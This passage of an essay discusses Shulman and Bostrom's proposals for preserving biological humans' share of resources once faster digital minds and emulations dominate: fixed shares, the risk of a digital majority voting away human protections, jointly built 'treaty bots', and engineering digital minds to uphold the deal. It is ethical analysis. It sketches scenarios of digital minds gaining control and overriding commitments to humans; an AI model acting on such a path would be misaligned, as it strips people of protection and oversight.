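A compromise can limit this cost by giving humans a fixed share rather than a fixed sum per person. The share can't run out, but each claimant gets less as the number of claimants grows. If uploaded humans can also claim part of it, fast copying could reduce a biological human's portion to almost nothing, as it could with a basic income. To prevent this, the share would have to be reserved for biological humans, or each upload's copies would have to split a single portion.

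A larger difficulty is that the emulations could change their minds. C appeals to both sides while the outcome is uncertain, but once the emulations are in control, a utilitarian among them can get B for certain. Some theories that base morality on agreement would give humans a large share when humans have great power over digital minds, but that support also weakens as humans lose power. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to keep one side from later trampling the other than to describe a future in which both do well.

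Ordinary democracy wouldn't stop it, since a digital majority could vote to change the property laws. An emulation society that ran at 1,000 times human speed and voted every four subjective years would hold an election about every day and a half, so the lender would face about 12,500 of them in 50 years. The majority might not need to be hostile. Another commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They would subsidize oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it, but anyone born later would have to pay the market rate.

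Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI might enforce permanent treaties. The two sides could build a "treaty bot" together, designed so that both could understand it. If the more sophisticated side could hide a flaw in the design, the weaker side could build it alone and let the stronger one inspect it. That would require the weaker side to be capable of building one, and humans might not be by the time they needed protection from much faster minds.

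### Minds made to agree

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes another way to make the compromise last, which is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and will design their successors to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom compare the privileges humans would keep to the support societies already give expensive minorities, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Unlike the British, who could abolish their monarchy if enough of them wanted to, these minds would have been designed not to want to end humans' privileges.

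Shulman and Bostrom recognize that this might wrong the minds. Parents teach their children to respect institutions, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to ensure that respect. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two reasons why digital minds might be different. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a human engineered to be dutiful might have other desires that the duty suppressed, while a digital mind could be designed without that conflict.

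Neither reason works well for an emulation. Its default character is that of the person whose brain was scanned. Making it defer to humans would mean changing values it already has, and its remaining desires could conflict with the new one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs specific motivations is not wrong in general, though particular ways of doing it may be. They also warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. An altered emulation might insist that it was happy to repay, but this would be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair to it.

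Choosing whom to copy would be less intrusive than altering minds. A lender could protect her loan by insisting that borrowers copy only people who already keep their word. But lenders could abuse selection too, by choosing the most submissive people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same arrangement among humans. Most of us would be glad to live among people who repay fair loans, but would not want to breed a class of people who hand over whatever their superiors ask for.
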